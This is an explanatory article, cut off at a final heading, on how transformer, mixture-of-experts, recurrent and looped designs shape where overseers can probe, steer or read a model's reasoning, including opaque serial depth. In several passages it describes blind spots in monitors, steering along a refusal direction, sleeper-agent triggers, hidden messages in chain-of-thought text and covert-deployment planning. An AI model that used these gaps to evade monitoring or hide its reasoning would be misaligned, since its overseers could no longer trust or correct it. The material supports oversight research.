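# How a model's architecture affects where it can be monitored and controlled

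## Where an overseer can read or intervene in a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use a design called the transformer. Overseers can judge a model by its answers. If they have its weights (the numbers set by training), they can also read the intermediate values it computes as it runs. There are a great many of these values, and most mean nothing to a person. The model's architecture, meaning its parts and how they are connected, determines how many values there are, the order in which they are computed, and which of them all later computation must pass through.

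An *oversight hook* is a point in a model's computation where an overseer can read a value, change it, or stop the output. Changing a value alters what the model does next, whereas reading it does not. A stopping hook is in practice a reading hook with a rule for when to stop the output, based on what is read.

### One token through a transformer

An overseer can first read or intervene at the prompt, where a filter can check the text and refuse it before the model computes anything. The model then looks up each token in an embedding table and gets a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. An overseer can read or replace this vector, but reading it adds nothing to the text. The token "bank", for example, has the same vector at this stage whether it refers to a river bank or a savings bank.

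The vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (also known as an MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

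$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. For the token "bank", each head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream of "bank". If "river" came earlier in the sentence, a head can add information that identifies the bank as a riverbank. An overseer can read the attention weights to see where a head took information from, and read the head's output to see what it carried over. The overseer can also change the output, for instance by setting it to zero. The weights are easy to plot, but Barez and colleagues report that they correlate only weakly with causal importance.

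The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the residual stream's size. Because the function acts on one neuron at a time, a single neuron may represent something meaningful, and an overseer can read it or turn it off. The residual stream has no such natural units. Rotating every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a concept in the stream usually lies along a direction that mixes many of its axes.

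Overseers look for such directions with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property of the input or of the computation. A linear probe on layer $\ell$ computes $\hat y = g(W h_\ell + b)$, where training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fit probes to hidden states from a middle layer of Google's Gemini. If a probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing the answer. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

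The residual stream is also the usual place to change a model's behaviour. *Activation steering* replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $v$ is often the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength.

Reading the stream after a layer gives the overseer the sum of everything that earlier parts have written, which is why so many hooks are placed there. But that sum is crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads erase what others wrote, so a signal that a probe finds at one depth may be gone at a later one. Because every part adds its output to the same stream, any part can influence any later one, even across many layers. *How Much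 Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) bases its definition of a *circuit* on this fact, describing it as a sparse subset of the model's parts and connections that is responsible for a given behaviour. A hook on one part therefore covers only what goes through that part, and information can still travel by other routes.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. Here an overseer can read the probabilities, change them (for example, by banning a token), or withhold the text. The model then runs again with the new token added to its input.

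### Design choices that move the hooks

Developers choose the number and position of these points mostly for speed and cost. As an example, the figures below describe DeepSeek-V4, a pair of models with publicly available weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The per-layer figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), and the totals and shares are calculated from them.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
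|---|---|---|
| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Attention heads per layer | 64 | 128 |
| Attention heads in all | 2,752 | 7,808 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Routed experts that run for each token | 6 | 6 |
| Share of routed experts that run | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Residual streams | 4 | 4 |

More layers and heads mean more places to attach a probe. More layers also let the model do more step-by-step work before it produces a token that people can read, which researchers measure as *opaque serial depth*. Attention has become harder to read in these models because most layers compress past tokens before attending to them, to save memory. Some of these layers keep one entry for every 4 tokens, and others keep one for every 128. An attention weight in these layers refers to a whole block of tokens, except within the nearest 128 tokens, which a separate window keeps uncompressed.

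The *experts* in the table are part of a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many separate feed-forward networks. A small component called the *router* scores these experts for each token and selects a few to process it. The share of experts active for a token is the *routing sparsity*, and a smaller share means sparser routing. This design adds the router's scores as a hook, but each expert's output is available only for the tokens routed to it.

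The last row of the table covers a change to the residual stream itself. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four streams for each token instead of one, and a learned mixer moves information between them at each step. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most interpretability tools are designed for a single stream and don't carry over directly. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured V4-Flash at 86 sites, two per layer, and found that a typical site used about two of the four streams. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most sites in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 dominated most sites in the second. A probe that read only stream 0 would therefore miss the dominant streams at most sites in the second half.

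*Fusion* is how and where a model combines images or sound with text. If image patches enter as tokens at the first layer, they pass through all the same later hooks as the text. If a separate network processes the image and passes its output to a later layer, the overseer gains a hook at that handover, but before it, no single place contains both the image and the text of a request.

Recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV carry a hidden state from token to token instead of using standard attention, so they have no ordinary attention pattern to inspect. In a purely recurrent model, the past can affect the future only through this state, which could make it a good place to monitor. But Barez and colleagues list as open questions how these states store information and how to trace cause and effect across their updates.

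Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. An overseer can read this text without a probe, edit it, or halt the model partway. The design determines how much reasoning there is to read. DeepSeek-V4 has one mode that writes no reasoning and two that do. When the model uses tools, it keeps all of its earlier reasoning in the conversation. In ordinary chat, the system drops the old reasoning when the user sends a new message, so an overseer who wants it must have saved a copy.

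### Four experts and one token

The mixture-of-experts layer shows how a hook can go blank. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, set out the standard form. For an input $x$ the router produces a score $s_i$ for each of $N$ experts. A softmax, one common choice, turns scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}.$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (*top-k* routing) and outputs $y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$, where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top $k$.

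Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$. The softmax gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The first two experts run, and the layer adds $0.64\,E_1(x) + 0.24\,E_2(x)$ to the residual stream. (Some models rescale the surviving weights so that they sum to one, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27.)

Now put a probe on the third expert's output. For this token it has no input at all, because the third expert never ran. An overseer who logs that as "nothing found" has made a mistake: the probe did not look. Selection does not guarantee a meaningful reading either, since Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert can run and still write almost nothing to the stream. A linear probe with direction $w$ on the residual stream after the layer always has something to read, namely

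$$w^\top h' + 0.64\, w^\top E_1(x) + 0.24\, w^\top E_2(x),$$

where $h'$ is the stream as it stood before the layer. This is the combined result, and from the total alone nobody can tell which expert supplied it. The router's scores fill in part of the gap, since they show which experts ran, though not what those experts computed.

In this example, a disturbance has to close a gap of 1 between the second and third experts' scores before the third replaces the second. The gap can be smaller for other tokens. One might have scores of 2, 0.55, 0.45 and −1, with softmax weights of 0.67, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.03. If the second score falls by 0.06 and the third rises by 0.06, the softmax weights hardly change. But the third expert now ranks second, so its weight in the output rises from zero to 0.15, and the second expert's falls from 0.16 to zero. If the second expert matters for safety, the output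 loses its contribution, and any probe attached to that expert gives no reading for this token.

Overseers can cause such swaps themselves. Barez and colleagues note that replacing activations at one mixture-of-experts layer may change which experts run in later layers, mixing the edit's direct effect with the effect of the rerouting. Hardware faults may also cause swaps.

Router designs vary. DeepSeek-V4 computes its scores with a different function, the square root of a softplus, and its first three mixture-of-experts layers assign experts by a fixed rather than learned rule, based only on the token's identity. In those layers, disturbing the activations cannot change which experts are used, and the choice of experts gives an overseer no information beyond the token itself.

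### Readable, used, changeable

It takes separate tests to show that a probe can find information at some point in a model, that the model uses the information there, and that an overseer can control the behaviour there. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not establish the next.

A probe tests only whether information is present in a model, not whether the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, lists this disconnect between the probe and the model as one of the main limitations. Later layers may not use the information, or the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property.

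Testing use requires an intervention. The bluntest is *ablation*, which means removing or blanking a component to see which behaviour changes. Amnesic probing is a finer version that removes only what a probe found. With $w$ the probe's direction, it replaces the activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and checks whether the model does worse. If it does, the information probably mattered (the removal can also damage neighbouring concepts). If it doesn't, less follows than one would like, because a second copy elsewhere in the model may have done the job. *Activation patching* goes the other way: it copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output follows.

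*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing and patching on a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count shapes in simple images. The two methods disagreed in both the middle and final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only poorly from the tokens that covered an object, yet copying such a token from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object was in both images. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same kind of token with over 90% accuracy, but patching it had no effect. The experiment used one small model and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

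*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds evidence that a probe can rely partly on features that don't drive the model's behaviour. Its experiments split activations into many candidate features and compared the ones a probe relied on with the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Removing the features in both groups flipped the model's output far more often than removing equally large sets of probe-only or random features.

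A monitor may only need to read a signal in the model, without anyone knowing whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. In that work, simple linear detectors on the residual stream separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score of over 99%, where chance is 50%. But if the model doesn't depend on the signal, further training could remove it and leave the behaviour in place.

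The claim that an overseer can control a model is separate from the claim that they can read it. Steering can change behaviour through side effects largely unrelated to the mechanism the overseer meant to target, and finding the right mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. One reason is the *hydra effect*, in which other components compensate for one the overseer has disabled.

### Concentrated and spread computation

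A function is *concentrated* if a few components carry it and *spread* if many do. To measure how information is routed among streams, Zhao and colleagues use the effective number $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where the $p_i$ are shares that sum to one. It equals 1 when one component has the entire share and $n$ when $n$ components share equally. For the softmax weights in the four-expert example, it is about 2.1. But this measure describes only routing, and a lot of information can pass through a component that does nothing vital, so finding where a function is located still requires ablation.

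*Legibility* is how much a monitor can learn from a given point in the computation. *Robustness to perturbation* is how well a behaviour, or a monitor's reading, survives when something disturbs the weights, activations or numerical settings. Concentrating a function in one place does not always make it more legible and less robust than spreading it out, because a model can spread a function as copies or as pieces. Copies make the function robust, and a probe on any one of them may still work. When the function is split into pieces, a monitor has to find and combine several of them, and the function may fail if any one piece does.

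In a model with 781 million parameters and four residual streams, Peng and colleagues found that the streams were closer to copies of one another. They blanked two streams at a time, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions went away. Restoring one stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair. Streams 1 and 3 held similar representations, but when both were blanked, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid only 67%.

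Tests on the much larger V4-Flash show that robustness also depends on the kind of disturbance. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the mixing between streams in layers 22 to 42, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 1.9%. Switching it off in layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity by 41%, but freezing each of those early mixers at its average setting raised it by only 0.2%. On these measures, the early layers are fragile to losing the mixing itself, but much less so to losing its token-by-token adjustments.

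Among safety functions, the trade-off is clearest in refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers compute a refusal direction in the residual stream as the difference between average activations on prompts that a model refuses and on prompts that it answers. Projecting a token's activation onto this direction takes a single dot product, so monitoring it takes very little compute. Intervening along the same direction strongly changes how often the model refuses, and anyone who holds the weights can do this, whatever their intentions. Barez and colleagues add that even when one direction works, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere, so a function may look more concentrated than it is.

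The central question is when gathering safety-relevant computation in a few places makes a model easier to monitor, and when it makes the model easier to break. A single component that carries a safety function is easy to watch, but it may also be a single point of failure, and a monitor that reads only that component can fail with it.

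## How much reasoning an architecture can hold between readable steps

A chain of thought helps an overseer most when the model can't do without it. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never from a later layer back to an earlier one. A result from layer 60 can reach layer 1 only if the model writes a token and takes it back as input. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers provide, some of the reasoning has to go through the text, which gives an overseer one place to monitor and control long reasoning.

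*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a point that people can read. An analyst can compute this number from a model's design before training.

### A network as a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a network's depth using *circuit depth*, a concept from computational complexity theory, because it is hard to define a layer well enough to count layers. An attention layer does more consecutive work than a single matrix multiplication, and it is unclear whether a rescaling step between two layers should count as a layer. To measure circuit depth, they break the network's computation into simple operations (gates) joined by wires that each carry one number. A gate either combines two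 numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

Depth measures the work that has to happen in sequence. If every gate had its own processor, a circuit would finish in a time proportional to its depth, however many gates it had. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the additions can be done in three rounds, with four in the first, two in the second and one in the third. In general, a sum of $n$ numbers has depth $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, the base-2 logarithm rounded up. Widening a network therefore adds little depth, while stacking more layers adds a lot.

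Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes with weights $\theta$, $P$ is a path, and $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, $C$ could be a giant lookup table of every possible input, and a design that reasons for a very long time might look shallow.

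Complexity theory gives some reason to think that low depth constrains a model. If widely believed conjectures hold, an ordinary computer can efficiently solve some problems that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One of them is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass (one run through all the layers). But these results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't identify any particular plan that a given model is too shallow to make.

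### Where the count restarts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all the runs of the network that produce a response, one for each token, as a single large circuit. An analyst then marks some of its nodes as readable. The prompt and the answer always count, and in an ordinary reasoning model so does every token of the chain of thought. For a readable node $u$, let $f_\theta^u$ be the function that computes $u$ from the nearest readable nodes before it. Then

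$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\ \mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta^{u}).$$

The count of opaque serial depth restarts at zero at each readable node. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does far more consecutive computation than one that answers immediately, but at the same sequence length both have the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems with high serial depth and low *opaque* serial depth.

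Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code already describes one. To compute the bound, an algorithm starts at a readable node and follows every route through the circuit until it reaches another readable node. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the largest total among the branches that follow. Applying a function to one number has depth 1, summing $n$ numbers has depth $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, and rearranging numbers has depth 0. The algorithm repeats this from every readable node, and the largest total is the bound.

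Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron applies a ReLU to its output, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights at the same time (1), sums the four products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
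- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and sums them (2), which makes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would make two of the sums one step longer and raise the bound to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13. If people could read the values after the second hidden layer, the count would restart there, splitting the path of 9 into paths of 6 and 3. The opaque serial depth would then be 6, the length of the longer path.

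### Bounds for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and with a calculator they wrote, which applies the algorithm to a model's code. Both sets of figures assume the longest input each model supports.

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Bound by hand | Bound by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
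| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the entire sequence of $T$ tokens and have a depth of $151 + 2\log_2 T$ each. Looking up the input token adds 19, a final rescaling adds 17, and scoring the vocabulary adds 12. The total is

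$$19 + 22 \cdot 169 + 4\,(151 + 2\log_2 T) + 17 + 12 = 4370 + 8\log_2 T,$$

which is 4,490 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps, while one more layer adds about 170.

These are steps of arithmetic, so a bound of 4,490 doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. A large part of the bound comes from routine rescaling. Gemma 3 rescales the residual stream four times per layer, and each rescaling takes 17 steps because it averages over the whole vector. Another rescaling inside attention takes 14 steps. Together they make up 82 of the 169 steps in a typical layer of the 1B model.

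The calculator's figures are 27% to 29% higher than hand-calculated ones because it misses shortcuts. For a neuron that multiplies six inputs by weights, sums them and adds a constant, the calculator may count the constant as a separate step and get a depth of 5, whereas a person would fold it into the sum and get 4. But the calculator takes seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours.

### How the bound grows in other designs

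Growth formulas show how the bound changes as a design gets bigger. Here $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the activations, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\mathrm{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of the bound | Longest route without a readable step |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | Up through the layers once |
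| Recurrent network | $O((L + T)\log D)$ | Up through the layers and along the whole sequence |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $O(L\,T_{\mathrm{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ | A full pass for every reasoning step |
| Black-box memory | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | Through every earlier use of the memory |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | Same as one pass of the network | One round of revision |

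In *continuous latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If nobody can read those states, each step adds a full forward pass to the opaque path. If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B takes 1,000 such steps before it answers, the bound rises from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. That is 385 times the bound for Gemma 3 27B, and a far larger increase than ordinary scaling could plausibly produce. If the same model wrote 1,000 tokens of text instead, the bound would stay at 4,490.

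A black-box memory stores activations from one query and feeds them into later ones. Each stored item may build on earlier ones, so the opaque path can keep growing as long as the system is in use. A memory stored as readable text doesn't lengthen that path. Text diffusion models write a whole block of text at once and revise it over several rounds. If each intermediate draft counts as readable, the count of opaque steps restarts at every round; otherwise, the rounds multiply the bound on that count, as latent steps do.

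The table's formula for recurrent networks assumes that each token's state has to wait for the previous one. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out that Mamba usually runs token by token but has a mathematically equivalent parallel form with only a logarithmic overhead in depth. Because the definition of opaque serial depth uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. The same is true, with a somewhat larger overhead, of DeltaNets, a related design that the open-weight model Kimi-K3 uses.

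*Looped transformers* run some or all of their layers several times before they produce a token. Looping the whole pass $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers. In September, Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses such a design, and safety researchers' worries that it would make the model harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, because those may have been no deeper than GPT-4.

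The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* says that a looped model, unlike older recurrent networks, passes no extra hidden state from token to token, so its depth doesn't build up over a whole response. That depends on which values the model can read from its attention cache, where it stores values computed for earlier tokens. If early loops on a new token can read values that late loops stored for the previous token, information can pass from late loops to early ones without going through text. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A figure like Pachocki's is therefore reassuring only if it covers the whole response, not just one token.

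### Do mixture-of-experts models have lower depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their calculator on a mixture-of-experts model that they built for the purpose, with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. It calculated a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower depth than dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing, but if they are right, the industry's move to mixture-of-experts models would help oversight.

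The test model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,570, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The test model is also narrower, at 2,048 against 3,840, which removes about one step from each sum over the width. It processes 512 tokens to Gemma's 128,000, but this makes little difference, since the hand-calculated bound for Gemma 3 12B would fall only from 8,754 to about 8,550 at 512 tokens.

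Rescaling may explain much of the remaining gap. Gemma 3 rescales the output of each attention and feed-forward part as well as the input, and rescales again inside attention. By the hand calculation, these extra rescalings account for 50 of the 179 steps in a typical layer of the 12B model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their test model as a "vanilla" transformer. If that model lacks them, removing them from Gemma too would bring the 6,570 down to about 4,700, leaving little of the gap for routing to explain. This estimate is rough because it applies proportions from the hand calculation to a figure from the calculator.

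The theory gives no reason to expect a large effect either. The growth formula for transformers doesn't depend on whether the model has experts or how many it has. Experts run in parallel, so adding more makes the circuit wider but not much deeper. Individual experts are often narrower than a dense feed-forward network, but making a network one-eighth as wide removes only 3 steps from one sum per layer, and choosing and combining the experts adds some steps back.

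A second comparison with the same calculator suggests the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for two Gemma 4 models at a length of 256,000 tokens. The layer and expert counts below come from Google DeepMind's official model card, *Gemma 4 31B*.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Dense | Mixture of experts |
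| Layers | 60 | 30 |
| Experts active for each token | None | 8 of 128, plus 1 shared |
| Bound by calculator | 13,750 | 21,235 |

The mixture-of-experts model has half the layers, but its bound is 54% higher. Engels and colleagues trace the higher bound to sorting. For efficiency, the code sorts the tokens by expert so that each expert can process its tokens as a batch, then sorts them back into their original order. Sorting a long sequence takes many consecutive operations, and the calculator counts them all. But the second sort undoes the first, so a better circuit would leave out both, and Engels and colleagues say the sorting adds no real depth.

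Without the sorting, the mixture-of-experts model should come out well below the dense one, because it has half as many layers. The two models are otherwise fairly similar in layout, and Raschka finds in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that both have five local attention layers for every global one. But the difference in the number of layers would hide any effect of routing. A proper test would replace one model's feed-forward networks with experts and keep the number of layers, width, rescaling and text length the same.

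The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one. With a fixed number of parameters, a developer who adds experts instead of layers gets a shallower model, and Gemma 4 may be an example. But a model can have many of both, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. For oversight, it matters more that both types of model have the same kind of limit. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise groups them together as designs that cannot reason at length without a chain of thought.

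### What a bound leaves open

As the Gemma 4 figures illustrate, an upper bound on depth is based on the shallowest circuit found so far, and a shallower one may exist. One model can therefore have a lower bound than another without having a lower true depth.

Even the exact depth would only show how much consecutive computation a model *could* do, and training may never teach it to use most of that depth for reasoning. Some harmful actions also need so little consecutive reasoning that they would fit into one forward pass of any modern model. Sheffield and colleagues accept this, but they are concerned with tasks such as planning a covert deployment of the model, which probably require developing a strategy and revising it repeatedly. Experiments are needed to measure how well models actually reason without text.

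The definition also counts circuits that nobody may ever build. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a shallow but impractical circuit might make a design look safer than it is. The size limit rules out lookup tables but perhaps not every such circuit, so for decisions about real systems they suggest counting only circuits that experts judge to be natural.

### Deciding which nodes count as readable

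The largest uncertainty comes from the choice of readable nodes. For Google's text diffusion model DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues calculate a bound 28.6 times that of its ordinary counterpart if the states between rounds are treated as unreadable, and 1.1 times if the same circuit's states are treated as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't formally define readability, but they offer two ways to judge it.

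One approach is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. The tester sets up cases with known answers. For example, they might add a hint to some prompts and check whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can tell which ones. Other tests ask the monitor which steps the model used to solve a problem, or what property its final response has. In a harder version, the tester searches for questions the monitor gets wrong, for example by prompting the model to hide what it is doing while still solving the task. In practice, the monitor is usually another language model, used as a cheap substitute for people.

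The other is to look at how the node was trained. Developers train language models to predict human text, so a model's use of a word should roughly match what people mean by it. On this view, a node is readable if training pushed it towards imitating human text or looking good to people, and only weakly towards anything else. A chain of thought from a model not trained further for reasoning meets both conditions. It is less clear whether reasoning models do, because reinforcement learning also rewards any chain of thought that leads to the right answer, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that this pressure is still much weaker than the pressure from the original training, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could change that. Ordinary activations inside the network fail the first condition.

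Where the training history leaves doubt, a paraphrase test can help. The tester rewrites the text so that its meaning stays the same and lets the model continue from the new version. If the model does worse, it may have relied on something in the original wording that people don't see. (It may also just be unused to the new style, so one earlier study first gave the models a little training on the texts.)

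Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that nothing is hidden. Transformers can in principle embed undetectable messages in ordinary-looking text, and the count still restarts at the tokens that carry them.

An overseer can also read a node without understanding the computation behind it. If one draft in a text diffusion model reads "The answer is 8" and the next reads "The answer is 7", the overseer can see that the model changed its answer but not why. A chain of thought often gives the reasons, because the model learned from people who wrote theirs down. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure this advantage, so two designs with the same depth can differ greatly in how much an overseer learns from them.

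### A rule that works before training

Of these tests, only the one based on training history can be applied to a model that doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a more specific version of it into a variant of the measure in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues later set the variant out in their paper. The variant is called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A set of nodes counts as a readable bottleneck only under the following conditions:

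- The model began with training to imitate media that people can understand, and the nodes produce output of that kind. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
- Later changes have not extended the output beyond the original tokens, for instance with continuous vectors or newly invented symbols.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data.

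The last condition rules out training a model to translate its hidden states into long passages of text and back at every step. Such a system would appear to reason in English while the text merely carried its activations. Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not send gradients (the signals that determine how each weight changes) back through the nodes. Gradients could turn the tokens into a private code much faster than reinforcement learning would.

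The variant also changes the arithmetic. Any function of two 32-bit values counts as one gate, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. Several small operations can then share one gate, and two 16-bit numbers can travel together as one value. For Gemma 3 1B the bound comes to

$$22 \cdot 73 + 4 \cdot 79 + 32 = 1954,$$

less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Neither figure is wrong, but a comparison between models means something only if both figures use the same rules and someone has worked equally hard to lower them. For a standard transformer with hidden width $d$ and sequence length $S$, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

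$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

No open-weight reasoning model examined had an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If this pattern and the historical growth in training compute continue, depth is projected to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A developer can double an existing model's depth immediately by looping it twice.

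NLS depth makes the choice of readable nodes much less open to dispute. The two teams disagree, for example, about models that pass on a weighted mixture of likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call these mixtures readable, since the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because a mixture is not one of the original tokens. With 1,000 reasoning steps, this choice changes the depth by a factor of 1,000. Unfamiliar designs still require some judgement, but developers can make it before they spend money on training.

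Although NLS depth is clearly defined, it doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the text. If reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, its tokens still count as readable and the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because requiring legible text would encourage developers to train the reasoning to look clean, which could make it less faithful. A low NLS depth therefore indicates that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but an overseer needs other evidence that the text is informative.

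The variant also doesn't solve the problem that depth may have little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measures as unusually deep because of how it mixes its four residual streams. Twice in every layer, the model runs a series of rescalings on a table of 16 numbers. Each series adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200 over 61 layers. These operations have no learned weights and handle very little information, so Sheffield and colleagues consider them incapable of dangerous reasoning and call the result a flaw in their definition. They regard Kimi-K3's extra depth as a real but moderate concern. A better measure might weight each path by how much computation happens along it.

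Outsiders can't check any of this for closed models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report opaque serial depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, using the same method for both and having an outside party verify the result. This would keep most of the architecture secret and cancel out much of the arbitrariness in how analysts count gates. Depth would still be an incomplete guide to multi-agent systems. If agents exchange parts of their attention caches, they can communicate in a form that people can't read, while the longest path through the system hardly grows.

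## Tests of hidden reasoning and what experts advise

The depth argument predicts that a model will be harder to monitor if its design lets it compute for longer between readable steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Tests on real models in 2026 only partly support the prediction. A text diffusion model with a far higher depth bound than its ordinary counterpart was about as easy to monitor. Monitorability also fell in several leading models, seemingly more because of training than depth.

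### How DiffusionGemma works

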